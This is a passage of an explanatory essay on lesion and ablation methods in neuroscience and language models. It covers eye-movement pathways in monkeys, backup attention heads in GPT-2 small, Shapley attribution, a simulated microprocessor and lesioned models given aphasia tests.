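| A, B and C | 0 |

An experimenter who removes one part at a time gets a score of 1 every time and may conclude that the job needs none of the three parts. Only removing A and B together shows that the job needs at least one of those two.

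If A and B work side by side, the experimenter can still tell B from C by recording their activity, because only B is active during the job. If A instead suppresses B, B stays silent until A fails. The eight scores remain the same, but neither single removals nor recordings from the intact system can now distinguish B, a dormant backup, from C, which is irrelevant. The experimenter has to remove A first and then test B and C.

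How much two parts depend on each other can be put into a number, their interaction:

interaction = loss from removing both − loss from removing A − loss from removing B

In the table, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. Two parts that contribute independently have an interaction of 0. The interaction is negative when the parts form a chain. If the task requires A to pass something to B, removing either part causes a loss of 1 and removing both still causes a loss of 1, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Removing one part at a time therefore makes parts that depend on each other look indispensable and parts that can replace each other look useless.

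### Two pathways for eye movements

Lesions in monkeys have produced the pattern in the table. Primates look around in quick eye jumps called saccades, often two or three a second. The frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain can each trigger them. Both areas connect directly to the brainstem circuits that control the eye muscles, and Bell and Bultitude note that electrically stimulating either one produces a saccade after a short delay.

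Schiller, True and Conway (1979) reported in *Effects of frontal eye field and superior colliculus ablations on eye movements* that disrupting one pathway caused only subtle deficits, while disrupting both abolished the control of saccades. In one of the tests, described in MIT's *The Neural Control of Visually Guided Eye Movements*, monkeys picked pieces of apple out of slots that pointed in different directions while the researchers tracked where they looked. Removing both frontal eye fields or both colliculi had a fairly small effect. After losing all four structures, the monkeys made practically no eye movements towards things they saw. They still picked out the apple and ate it, so they had kept their appetite and the use of their hands.

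*Saccade-related activity in the prefrontal cortex* reports that deficits after frontal eye field lesions were temporary, whereas those after paired lesions showed little recovery. Shock in the connected areas is an unlikely explanation for the lasting loss because it would probably have worn off. But the paired lesions had removed two of the main inputs to the brainstem circuits. The experiment shows that these circuits need at least one of the two inputs, but not whether they need it for specific instructions or only for enough excitation to work at all.

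The frontal eye field and the colliculus are not interchangeable. Schiller and Chou (1998), in *The effects of frontal eye field and dorsomedial frontal cortex lesions*, gave monkeys a harder task, with two or more targets that appeared at slightly different times. Lesions of the frontal eye field alone produced large, long-lasting deficits on this task. The area had looked dispensable in earlier tests because those were easy enough for the colliculus to handle.

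Temporary silencing gives another reason to doubt that the pathways are independent. Bell and Bultitude describe an experiment in which researchers silenced the colliculus with the anaesthetic lidocaine and then stimulated the frontal eye field. If the frontal eye field's pathway were independent, the saccades should have been normal. Instead, about half the stimulations produced no saccade, and in the rest the eyes landed in unusually variable places. *Dynamic control of eye-head gaze shifts by a spiking neural network model* cites a more severe result from large injections of muscimol into both colliculi, after which a monkey could make no saccades to things it saw, only some very slow spontaneous movements. After permanent lesions of both colliculi, accurate movements return after a considerable time, but they are slower and start later.

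The frontal eye field seems to depend on the colliculus in the intact brain and to work without it only after recovery. The scores in the table come from monkeys tested some time after surgery, but losing the colliculi alone already causes a substantial deficit on the day of the damage.

### Blind again after a second lesion

A second lesion can show what recovery from the first depended on. In *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision*, Wurtz (2015) describes how he and a colleague removed part of a monkey's primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. The monkey could no longer detect brief flashes in the matching part of its visual field or aim its eyes at them. Within a month it could do both again.

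The missing cortex had not grown back, so some other route must have been carrying the visual information. The researchers suspected the superior colliculus, which also receives signals from the eyes. A lesion there alone did not stop monkeys from detecting flashes. But when the researchers added one to the cortical lesion, the monkey was blind wherever both lesions affected the same part of the visual field, and it stayed blind for the remaining 4 to 15 weeks of the experiments.

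The overlap rules out general illness, poor motivation and the strain of a second operation as explanations for the blindness, because the monkey could still see in places that only one lesion affected. Wurtz suggests that the same route may underlie blindsight, in which people with extensive damage to the visual cortex respond to things in the blind part of their visual field.

Wurtz adds that tests after a lesion always measure the combined effect of the loss and the recovery so far. A second lesion separates the two better than waiting does, because it can remove a suspected source of the recovery.

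### Degeneracy and redundancy

The colliculus and the visual cortex are different structures that can both support detecting a flash. Neuroscientists call this degeneracy. Redundancy, in the narrow sense, means having several copies of the same thing. The two sides of the premotor cortex in mice come closer to redundancy, since researchers had to silence both to erase a planned movement.

Price and Friston (2002), in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, explain why degeneracy is hard to detect in people. If several systems can each do a task and more than one becomes active, a scan of healthy volunteers can't show that any one of them would have been enough. Studies of patients with damage to one system can't show this either, because the patients may perform normally. Price and Friston conclude that researchers have to alternate between scanning healthy people, observing deficits after brain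 damage, and scanning patients.

Suppose two regions become active when healthy people read a word. A patient who has lost one region still reads well, so that region isn't necessary. A scan of this patient shows that the other region is active, which suggests that it is sufficient. To test this, researchers would need patients who have lost both. They can't arrange such damage, and stroke damage follows the blood vessels, so these patients may be very rare, or may always have extensive damage elsewhere.

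The distinction also affects how to look for backups. Two degenerate systems usually differ in what else they can do, and a suitable task will reveal the difference, whereas no task can separate two identical copies. Schiller and Chou's harder test revealed such a difference for the frontal eye field. The backup heads of GPT-2 small also look degenerate rather than redundant, because only four of the eight that Wang and colleagues listed attend to the right name and copy it as the name movers do.

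### Alternatives or links in a chain

Two areas may matter for the same ability because either can do the job or because one passes information to the other. Bell and Bultitude describe a method that can help to distinguish these cases, the crossed-lesion disconnection technique. It takes advantage of the fact that most areas exist on both sides of the brain:

1. The researchers destroy area A in the left hemisphere and area B in the right.
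2. The animal still has one A and one B, which can cooperate through the fibres between the hemispheres. It usually shows little or no deficit.
3. The researchers cut those fibres.

Researchers can remove brain area A from one hemisphere and area B from the other, then cut the connections between the hemispheres. If an ability needs A and B in sequence, it fails, because neither hemisphere has both. If either area is enough, the operation should do little harm, because each hemisphere still has one. Removing both areas from both hemispheres would abolish the ability in either case, so it could not distinguish the two arrangements. Researchers have used this method of removing a different area from each hemisphere to study object recognition, reward, learning and memory.

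### When a second lesion restores vision

In the Sprague effect, a second brain lesion reduces a deficit caused by the first. Wurtz describes the classic case, in which a cat that has lost part of its visual cortex on one side responds less to things on the opposite side of its visual field, as if blind there. If researchers then remove the superior colliculus on the undamaged side of the brain, the cat again turns towards things on the affected side of its visual field.

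The cat's ability to turn towards what it saw had therefore survived the cortical lesion, but other tissue suppressed it until the second lesion. If the cortical lesion alone causes a deficit of 1 and adding the collicular lesion removes the whole deficit, the interaction is 0 − 1 − x, where x is the deficit from the collicular lesion alone. As long as x isn't negative, the interaction is −1 or lower.

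According to *Seeing without a Scene*, the cats recovered their vision because the original lesion accidentally cut fibres from the substantia nigra, a region deep in the midbrain, and not because the colliculi inhibit each other. Some of these fibres run through the colliculus on their own side, cross the midline and inhibit the colliculus on the other side. Cutting them freed the colliculus on the side of the cortical damage to direct the cat's attention again. When researchers instead destroyed the colliculus with ibotenic acid, which spares passing fibres, the cats' vision did not return.

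Removing the negative heads of GPT-2 small after the name movers improves the model's answer, which loosely parallels the recovery of vision Wurtz describes in cats after a second brain lesion. But removing the negative heads also improves the answer in the intact model, whereas a cat with an undamaged cortex has no lost vision to regain.

Accidental damage has misled researchers in the other direction too, by making two structures look as if they could stand in for each other. Bell and Bultitude recount an experiment by Mortimer Mishkin on monkeys' memory for objects. The monkeys did slightly worse after losing either the amygdala or the hippocampus, and much worse after losing both. Researchers concluded that the two structures were responsible for recognising objects. But Mishkin had removed them by suction, which also damaged the neighbouring cortex. Later lesions of that cortex alone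 caused similar deficits. When researchers destroyed the amygdala and hippocampus with a toxin that spared the cortex and the passing fibres, the monkeys had no deficit.

A combined brain lesion requires more extensive surgery than either lesion alone, so it can produce a large interaction by damaging a third area. In a neural network, the experimenter can remove exactly the chosen components, which rules out this source of error.

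### Finding backups by removing the primary heads first

Gong and colleagues adapted the logic of the paired lesion to attention heads. Their proof that measurements on the intact model can miss a backup rests on an invented example. Let q be 1 while the primary heads work and 0 after their removal. Let b and n be the outputs of two other heads, each equal to 1 until the experimenter sets it to 0. Suppose that the right answer's score is

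score = q + (1 − q) × b

The output n doesn't appear in the formula, so that head is irrelevant. With the primary heads in place, q is 1 and the term with b vanishes, so setting either b or n to 0 doesn't change the score. The gradient, which measures how fast the score changes when an output changes slightly, is also 0 for both heads. Their outputs are the same too, so any measure that uses only these three facts gives both heads the same rating. Once the primary heads are removed, q is 0 and the score equals b. Removing the backup head then reduces the score to 0, while removing the irrelevant head still has no effect.

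One example is enough to prove that such measures can fail, but not that they fail badly on real models, whose backups may not be fully dormant. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how closely the size of their output rose and fell with that of the name movers. This ranking required no removals and identified the known backups nearly as well as their own method. The proof doesn't cover this measure, which compares heads with one another instead of rating each alone.

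Their own method, conditional co-ablation, removes each remaining head twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the primary heads:

growth of a head = E(change from removing it when the primary heads are gone) − E(change from removing it from the intact model)

E summarizes a change in the logits of all tokens as one number, the variance of the change across tokens, weighted by the probability that the intact model gave each token and averaged over prompts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intact model gives "Mary" and "John" a probability of 0.5 each. Removing a head from the intact model lowers only the logit of "Mary", by 1, so E is 0.25. Once the name movers have been removed, removing the same head lowers that logit by 2, so E is 1. The head's growth is the difference, 0.75. A head with the same E in both conditions has a growth of 0, however large that E is.

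With the three name movers as the primary heads, the co-ablation ranking scored 0.941 at picking out the eight known backups, so a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time. The best standard measure that uses only the intact model scored 0.665. Measuring each head's importance only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, because that list also includes heads that were already important before the removal. However, only four of the first eight heads in the co-ablation ranking were known backups.

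Removing parts together also shows how much of their effect was hidden when they were removed separately. The table shows how much the gap between the right and the wrong name fell from its starting value of 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of the losses when removed one at a time | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

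Removing all eleven heads together caused a loss 1.9 times the sum of their individual losses. For random sets of the same size, the joint loss was about equal to the sum, so the extra damage doesn't come merely from removing many heads. The model still kept about half its gap, so these eleven heads don't account for the whole ability.

Some of the missing heads may not be on the known list. Gong and colleagues measured how far the circuit's response to losing the name movers differed from the whole model's. The mismatch was 0.47 for the circuit without its backups, 0.30 with the eight known backups, 0.24 with the eight heads that had the largest growth, and 0.18 with the heads that had the largest effects after the name movers were removed, most of which are not known backups. But a close match in size alone doesn't show that the added heads are the right ones.

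### The need to know the primary heads

Co-ablation requires knowing which heads to remove first. To see how much this choice matters, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random trios of heads for the 16 trios most similar to the name movers in the damage they caused, the size of the change in the output and their position in the network. Using these trios as the primary heads gave an average score of 0.40, worse than guessing. Using the S-inhibition heads, which belong to the same circuit as the name movers but do a different job, gave a score of 0.688.

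Smaller mistakes in choosing the heads lower the score less. Adding one unrelated head to the name movers lowered it from 0.94 to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Leaving out one or two name movers did not lower it.

This requirement looks circular, because the backups hide the importance of the primary heads and are themselves hidden while the primary heads are intact. In a network, researchers can avoid the problem by measuring each head's direct effect, which doesn't depend on how later components respond. Gong and colleagues selected heads that attend to the right name and copy it, then ranked them by their direct contribution to the answer in the intact model. The top three were the three name movers. No comparable measure exists for brains, so researchers planning a paired lesion rely on anatomy, recordings, stimulation and the results of earlier lesions.

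GPT-2 small is the only model with a documented list of backup heads. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed the four strongest induction heads together with ten more heads chosen by the method being tested. The heads that co-ablation chose did more damage than ten random heads in all eight models. On average, the loss was 6.7 times that with random heads, compared with 6.9 times for a gradient method that examines only the intact model. A head can score well on this test whether or not it is a backup, as long as removing it does damage, so the results give no clear reason to prefer co-ablation outside GPT-2 small.

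### Preemption and the two rock throwers

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, even though the bottle would have broken without it. We therefore can't identify the cause just by asking what would have happened otherwise. Philosophers call this preemption, where one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect.

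In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) treat the name movers of GPT-2 small as Suzy and the backups as Billy. They borrow a solution from the study of causation, which holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle. If we then remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw counts as a cause again.

In a language model, this means preventing some later heads from responding to the ablation:

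effect = score on the normal prompt − score after changing M and pinning W

M is the set of heads under test. The experimenter replaces their outputs with those they would have produced on an altered prompt, such as one in which a third name replaces the second "John". W is a set of later heads that the experimenter pins, or holds at their outputs on the normal prompt. The rest of the network responds as usual. If W is empty, this is an ordinary ablation of M, with replacement outputs taken from another prompt.

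With nothing pinned, the backups had a larger effect than the name movers, 0.74 against 0.14. By this measure, the name movers look much less important than their backups, even though they contribute most to the output. Averaged over different choices of W, the effect of the name movers rose to 1.16, while that of the backups fell to 0.60.

Many heads, such as the S-inhibition heads, matter only because later heads use their output. Pinning all the later components would leave only a head's direct effect, so these heads would look useless. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore average over many choices of W, which also means they don't need to know in advance which heads are the backups.

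The correction was less useful for finding circuits automatically. The search program draws random sets of heads, measures the effect of changing each set, and makes heads from successful sets more likely to be drawn again. The sets shrink as the search goes on, from twenty heads to one in GPT-2 small, for example. Pinning all the eligible later heads made the results worse in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, pinning helped the program find heads whose removal spared other tasks, but the resulting circuits were worse in other respects. By default, the program pins no heads in any of the three models.

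Part of the explanation is that if a name mover and its backup are in the same set, changing both reveals their joint effect without any pinning. The tests also gave higher scores to circuits whose removal disables a task while the rest of the model is free to change in response. Disabling the task requires removing the backups too, so a ranking that gives them less credit is at a disadvantage. Pinning is better suited to finding out which heads perform the task in the intact model.

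Searching over sets of heads also improved only slightly on ranking heads by single removals. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested five tasks in each of the three models and scored how thoroughly removing a few top-ranked heads disabled the task, with 1 meaning as thoroughly as changing every head. With one standard setting per model, their method averaged 0.65, against 0.64 for the ranking by single removals. After subtracting the harm to other tasks, the averages were 0.48 and 0.47. Choosing the best setting for each task afterwards raised their method's average from 0.48 to 0.54, but the ranking by single removals had no settings to choose from. These results fit Rushing and Nanda's view that single ablations usually find the important heads despite self-repair.

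### Sharing the credit between parts

In the opening table, pinning gives all the credit to whichever part does the job in the intact system. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for fairly sharing out what a group has earned together, instead divides the credit among all the parts that could do it. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, applied it to lesion data in which researchers had disabled several elements at once.

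A part's Shapley value is the drop in the score when that part is removed, averaged over all possible orders of removing the parts one after another until none is left. The parts in the opening table can be removed in six orders.

| Order of removal | Charged to A | Charged to B | Charged to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
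| C, A, B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The whole loss is assigned to whichever of A and B is removed later, so on average each gets half, and C gets nothing. The values always add up to the total loss, which is 1 here, while the losses from single removals add up to 0.

If A suppresses B, the methods give different answers about the same system.

| Measure | A | B | C |
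|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the part alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removing the part after A has gone | (already removed) | 1 | 0 |
| Removing the part while the others keep their normal outputs | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The results differ because each method measures something different. Pinning identifies A as the part that normally does the job, and removing A first identifies B as the part that would take over. The Shapley value measures how much the job depends on each part, averaged over all states of damage. It uses only the eight scores, so it is the same whether B is inactive or works alongside A in the intact system.

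The name movers and backups of GPT-2 small also have nearly equal average losses if we treat them as the only two parts and use Gong and colleagues' joint losses. Removing the name movers adds 0.28 to the loss if they go first and 1.30 − 0.30 = 1.00 if they go after the backups, which averages 0.64. The same calculation gives 0.66 for the backups.

An equal split can hide how the parts are related. Two parts that each do half of a job and cannot replace each other would also have values of 0.5. Keinan and colleagues therefore measure the interactions between parts as well as each part's contribution.

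### The price of testing combinations

Ten parts can be intact or missing in 1,024 combinations. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations, too many for any computer to test. Testing only pairs of heads would still take 10,296 ablations. Gong and colleagues keep the number manageable by holding the first removal fixed. Their method needs 283 runs for each batch of prompts in GPT-2 small and takes about six seconds, or six minutes in Llama-3.1-8B. However, it can find backups only for the heads they chose to remove.

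Researchers can also estimate Shapley values from a random sample of combinations. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe a similar shortcut, which compares the average loss from random sets that include a given head with the average loss from sets of the same size that don't. They found that it took too much computation for their largest model. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) use the Shapley method on modern networks, where a unit may affect thousands of pixels or tokens and so needs a value for each.

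Most combinations of removed parts are far from the system's normal state, and sampling doesn't solve this problem. If parts are removed in random order, on average half of the others are already missing when a given part is removed. A head's value then depends largely on what it does in badly damaged models, where the remaining components receive signals that never occurred in training. A head that compensates for a single loss may do nothing useful in a model that has lost seventy heads.

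Each permanent lesion in an animal lets researchers test only one more combination of lesions, and they cannot return the animal to an earlier state. Keinan, Hilgetag and colleagues (2004) point out in *Causal localization of neural function* that most lesion studies use single lesions, and this limit may be the reason. Reversible silencing lets researchers test several combinations in the same animal, and Keinan and colleagues applied their method to data from such experiments.

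The calculation also assumes that each combination of removed parts has one score. This is true for a language model with fixed weights, because the order and timing of the removals don't affect the result, but it may not be true for a brain. The monkey that lost part of its visual cortex was at first blind to flashes in the affected part of its visual field, but could see them a month later with the same tissue missing.

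## Applying the lesion method of neurology to artificial systems

Nobody knows what every part of a brain does, so researchers can't fully check the conclusions of a brain lesion study. They can test the lesion method on some artificial systems whose parts have known functions because engineers designed them. If the method's reasoning is sound, researchers using it should be able to identify those functions correctly.

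### Removing a chip's transistors one by one

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulated copy to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They disabled one transistor at a time in the simulation and checked whether each game still started.

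In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time from a simulated MOS 6502 processor and tested whether it could still run three video games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors stopped none of the games, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three. Only one or two of the games needed each of the other 385. By the usual logic of lesion studies, a transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong is a Donkey Kong transistor, but Jonas and Kording call this kind of finding "grossly misleading".

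The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries out a simple operation such as adding two numbers, and moves on to the next. No part of it is dedicated to a particular game. But if Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that uses a certain instruction when it starts, the transistors that decode it will look specific to Donkey Kong, although any other program with the same instruction would need them too. Jonas and Kording doubt that their map would hold for other games.

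The map of fatal transistors also did not show how the chip is organised. A few transistors form a logic gate, several gates form an adder for one binary digit, and a row of these adders forms part of the arithmetic unit. Engineering students learn the chip this way.

Imprecise damage and relearning can make lesion studies misleading, but neither affected the simulated microprocessor, because each lesion removed exactly one transistor and the chip can't relearn anything. Jonas and Kording partly blame the games the processor ran, since each game uses many functions at once. They think the removals would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they study a narrow task such as naming the indirect object, but a narrow task can also make it hard to see a component's general role, as it did with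 head 10.7 in GPT-2 small.

Many of the chip's transistors are vital on their own, while most animals can lose a single neuron without visible harm. We can therefore learn little about brains from the proportion of transistor removals that are fatal. But in both chips and brains, it is hard to infer a part's function from the failures that follow its removal.

### Lesions that point to the wrong area

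Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, simulated a network closer to a brain, modelled on the connections between the thalamus and the cortex. They damaged parts of the model and calculated how far activity fell elsewhere. When they applied every kind of inference that researchers use to assign functions to damaged areas, including the double dissociation, each readily led to functions being assigned to the wrong areas.

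A hypothetical network shows how this can happen. Area X understands speech and area Y produces it. Areas A and B do neither, but they supply the excitation that X and Y need. X and Y each stop working if they lose more than half of it.

| Damaged area | Excitation left in X | Excitation left in Y | Understanding | Speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 80% | lost | intact |
| B | 80% | 20% | intact | lost |

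A patient with damage to A and another with damage to B would have opposite deficits. Because of diaschisis, a neurologist would wrongly place understanding in A and speaking in B.

Young and colleagues also proposed a more formal method of inference, in which knowing the connections is necessary but not sufficient. They tried it on a simple network that reproduces the Sprague effect, in which a second lesion restores an animal's ability to turn towards what it sees. In this network, the effects of lesions did reveal which structures contributed to which functions, but this is only modest evidence that the method would work in a brain. Alstott, Breakspear and colleagues (2009), in *Modeling the Impact of Lesions in the Human Brain*, later simulated lesions in a model built from maps of the whole human cortex. They noted that the effects of real lesions often depend unpredictably on their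 location.

Some of these errors come from removing one part at a time. Fakhar and Hilgetag wrote *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022) partly in response to the chip experiment. They used an evolutionary algorithm to design a small network that plays Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human.

Silencing the network's neuron 0 hardly changed the score, but cutting one of its 11 connections, a loop from the neuron back to itself, did more damage than cutting any other connection in the network. The loop appears to restrain the neuron's own activity. Without it, the neuron probably sends a signal that disrupts the network more than silencing the neuron does.

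Fakhar and Hilgetag then removed parts in many combinations and estimated each neuron's Shapley value, its average contribution across those combinations. Neuron 0 now ranked first. They conclude that single lesions gave biased results. But nobody assigned functions to these neurons in advance, so the Shapley ranking cannot be checked against a known answer either. The contradiction between neuron 0 and its own loop is stronger evidence of bias, because it appears within the single removals.

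Joint lesions are much harder to obtain from patients than from artificial networks. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, divided each hemisphere into eight regions, which can be damaged or intact in 256 combinations. They had only 77 patients with left-hemisphere strokes, so they used a statistical model to predict the scores for the missing combinations.

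### Why opposite deficits seemed to prove separate modules

For much of neuropsychology, the double dissociation was the best protection against misreading a single deficit. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the textbook example. Damage to Broca's area impairs speech production, and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension. Since neither ability is simply more fragile than the other, the two must depend on at least partly different things. That conclusion is fairly safe if the tests are reliable. But many neuropsychologists went further and inferred that those things were separate modules, each dedicated to one ability and able to work without the other. This assumes that the mind consists of modules, which the argument was supposed to establish.

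### A double dissociation without such modules

Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) used a simulated reader to show that opposite deficits don't prove separate modules. It built on the networks in Plaut and Shallice's *Deep dyslexia* (1993), named after a disorder in which people misread words as related ones, such as "forest" as "tree". According to *Commentary on Thomas*, the simulated reader learned to turn a word's spelling into its meaning, represented as a set of features. Feed-forward connections carried signals from spelling towards meaning, and recurrent connections fed activity back so that a word's features could support one another.

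Concrete words had more features than abstract ones. In a word like "dog", a few correct features can call up many others through the recurrent connections, so the word survives a poor signal from the spelling. A word like "truth" gets less support of this kind and depends more on the feed-forward connections. Damage therefore had opposite effects:

| Damaged connections | Words with the larger deficit |
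|---|---|
| Feed-forward | abstract |
| Recurrent | concrete |

Every word used both kinds of connections, and the network contained no module for either kind of word. A neuropsychologist who saw only the two deficits would have inferred a module for each. Random damage within a single pathway could also produce either deficit, depending on which connections it hit.

This last result suggests that some double dissociations arise by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes that argument with a network that has only one route and one mechanism. As an invented example, suppose researchers randomly damage 1,000 copies of such a network and compare each copy's scores on two kinds of words. If the differences average zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 23 copies will do at least 20 points worse on one kind, and another 23 will do at least 20 points worse on the other.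 Picking one copy from each group gives a double dissociation. Case studies in neurology carry this risk because researchers write up the striking patients.

Defenders of the double dissociation answer that neuropsychologists don't need to treat it as a proof. Like other data, it supports the theory that explains it best, which is often a theory of separate systems. They can add that the two sets of connections in Plaut's network do different work, so the opposite deficits correctly reveal a division, but one between ways of processing any word rather than between kinds of words. Some modellers also maintain that networks with their work spread evenly over all their connections don't produce valid double dissociations.

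Unlike Plaut's network, people may have an additional system for abstract concepts. *Is there a semantic system for abstract words?* argues that they do, based on evidence that includes brain scans, people with deep dyslexia, and some patients with semantic dementia or herpes encephalitis who keep abstract concepts better than concrete ones. If this is right, the conclusion that Plaut's network cast doubt on is partly true. It still can't be safely inferred from the deficits alone, because the network shows that the same deficits can arise without such a system.

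The psychologist Nick Chater holds that double dissociation isn't a reliable general method for finding out how the mind is organised, and that researchers should judge each deficit on its merits alongside other evidence. Even a single dissociation can be informative if a rival theory can't reproduce it. People with phonological dyslexia, for example, can still read familiar words but have trouble with invented ones, a pattern that some network models of reading reproduce poorly.

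### Giving damaged language models an aphasia test

Plaut built his network to imitate human reading, but recent studies damage general-purpose language models and test them like patients. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, published in May 2026, Nathan Roll and colleagues at Stanford lesioned five models of about a billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each lesion zeroed 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the weights in one matrix of one layer. Four of the matrices are in the layer's attention block, where they determine which earlier words a head attends to and what it copies, and the other three are in its MLP.

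The damaged models answered 20 prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, which tests whether they can produce connected text, understand words and sentences, and repeat phrases. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash checked 112,426 answers for symptoms of aphasia. It also checked 6,000 human texts, 1,000 from people with each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without aphasia. In one typical failure, a model described a scene by writing "The boy is pushing the girl" over and over.

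MLP damage produced at least one symptom in 59.4% of answers and attention damage in 56.8%, so neither was clearly worse. MLP damage led to more answers with unclear meaning, stock phrases or drift from the subject, while attention damage caused more problems with phonology and fluency. The differences were small (2.2 percentage points for unclear meaning), but the general contrast held in all three model families and under a different scoring model. Because these models produce only text, the "phonological" symptoms are oddities of wording or spelling that resemble speech errors.

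Lesions in early layers produced most of the semantic and syntactic symptoms, and phonological and fluency symptoms peaked with lesions about 60% of the way through the network. Lesions beyond about 70% had almost no effect.

The models' symptoms had a different mix from those of people. Each column below includes a minority of texts from undamaged speakers or models.

| Symptom | Human texts | Model texts |
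|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition in a loop | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Part of the last difference comes from the method, because the models always chose the highest-scoring next token, which tends to trap them in loops. But the symptoms also combined differently. In a smaller set of texts marked by speech and language specialists, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, compared with only three in models. Fifty of the 306 human texts matched a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of the 255 model texts did. Roll and colleagues conclude that human aphasia patterns reflect how the human brain is organised, rather than what damage to any language system would produce.

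### When damage to one layer goes unnoticed

In a model with seven billion parameters, damaging a single layer produced no symptoms that the test could detect, and damaging pairs of components had very little effect. Symptoms appeared when the researchers damaged several layers at once. Removing a quarter of the weights from the MLP layers' gate matrices caused 41% of answers to fall into loops, while the same damage to the attention layers' key matrices left the rate near its baseline, at 2%.

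Self-repair could explain why single lesions had no effect. McGrath and colleagues found that a model of the same size made up for about 70% of the direct effect of a missing middle attention layer. But simple redundancy would give the same pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four layers each add 1.0 to the right token's logit and that the strongest rival has a logit of 2.5. Removing one layer leaves 3.0, so the model still picks the right token. Removing two leaves 2.0, so it picks the rival. The remaining layers contribute the same amount as before, so no self-repair has taken place.

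The example also shows that the test is coarse, since the right token lost a quarter of its logit without any change in the text. One matrix in one layer is usually a smaller share of a large model than of a small one, so the larger model may have received a milder lesion. Training had an influence as well as size. Among the small models, those trained to follow instructions showed 81% fewer symptoms than versions without that training, though the mix of symptoms was similar.

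To distinguish redundancy from self-repair, researchers would have to record what the later layers add to the right token's logit before and after the lesion. These contributions would rise under self-repair but stay the same under redundancy. Roll and colleagues scored only the text, so their study doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Models that resemble types of patients

Four months earlier, in January 2026, Wang, Zheng and colleagues reported in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* that lesions can produce recognisable types of aphasia. The group (not the Wang and colleagues who studied GPT-2 small) compared an ordinary transformer, OLMo, with a mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE. In each of OLMoE's layers, a router sends every token to eight of 64 small sub-networks called experts.

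They chose what to damage in three steps:

1. They trained one copy of each model on speech from people with Broca's aphasia and another on speech from people with Wernicke's aphasia.
2. They ranked the experts, or in OLMo the groups of MLP neurons, by how much each contributed to this training.
3. They overwrote up to 2% of the units, starting from the top of a ranking, with random weights.

Wang and colleagues then gave the damaged models a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a clinical test scored from 0 to 100. Scores fell as the damage grew, and fell further than after random lesions of the same size. When asked "How are you today?", OLMoE with damage to its Broca-linked units answered only "Yes". In OLMoE, damage to the Wernicke-linked units lowered the score faster than damage to the Broca-linked units, while in OLMo both kinds of damage led to similar final scores. The researchers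 think this suggests that language functions are more separate in OLMoE, the mixture-of-experts model.

The evidence for distinct types is weaker than the title suggests. The score measures severity, so two curves that fall at different speeds don't show two syndromes. The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, barely above the clinical threshold of 93.8, so even slight damage would count as aphasia. A separate classifier told Broca-like from Wernicke-like output with 80 to 95% success, but it was tested on copies trained to imitate patients' speech, not on the lesioned models.

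The random lesions are also a limited control. Units that contribute heavily to training on patients' speech may matter for language of any kind, in which case damaging them would do more harm than damaging random units, whatever the patients' diagnosis. Ranking the units using healthy people's speech would test this.

Roll and colleagues also found some resemblance when they looked for it, since some lesions came closer than others to certain types of aphasia. However, they argue that the differences in the full set of symptoms are much larger. The main disagreement between the two studies is therefore over how much weight to give a selected resemblance.

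### Which pictures are hard to name

A model could make each type of error in the same proportion as a patient while failing on different words. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) therefore compared errors picture by picture. The participants were 88 people who still had aphasia more than six months after a stroke. They named 175 pictures, most of them in several sessions. The model was LLaVA 1.6, which accepts images and has a language component of 13 billion parameters. The researchers added varying amounts of random noise to its weights, one layer at a time, and collected about 37 million naming attempts.

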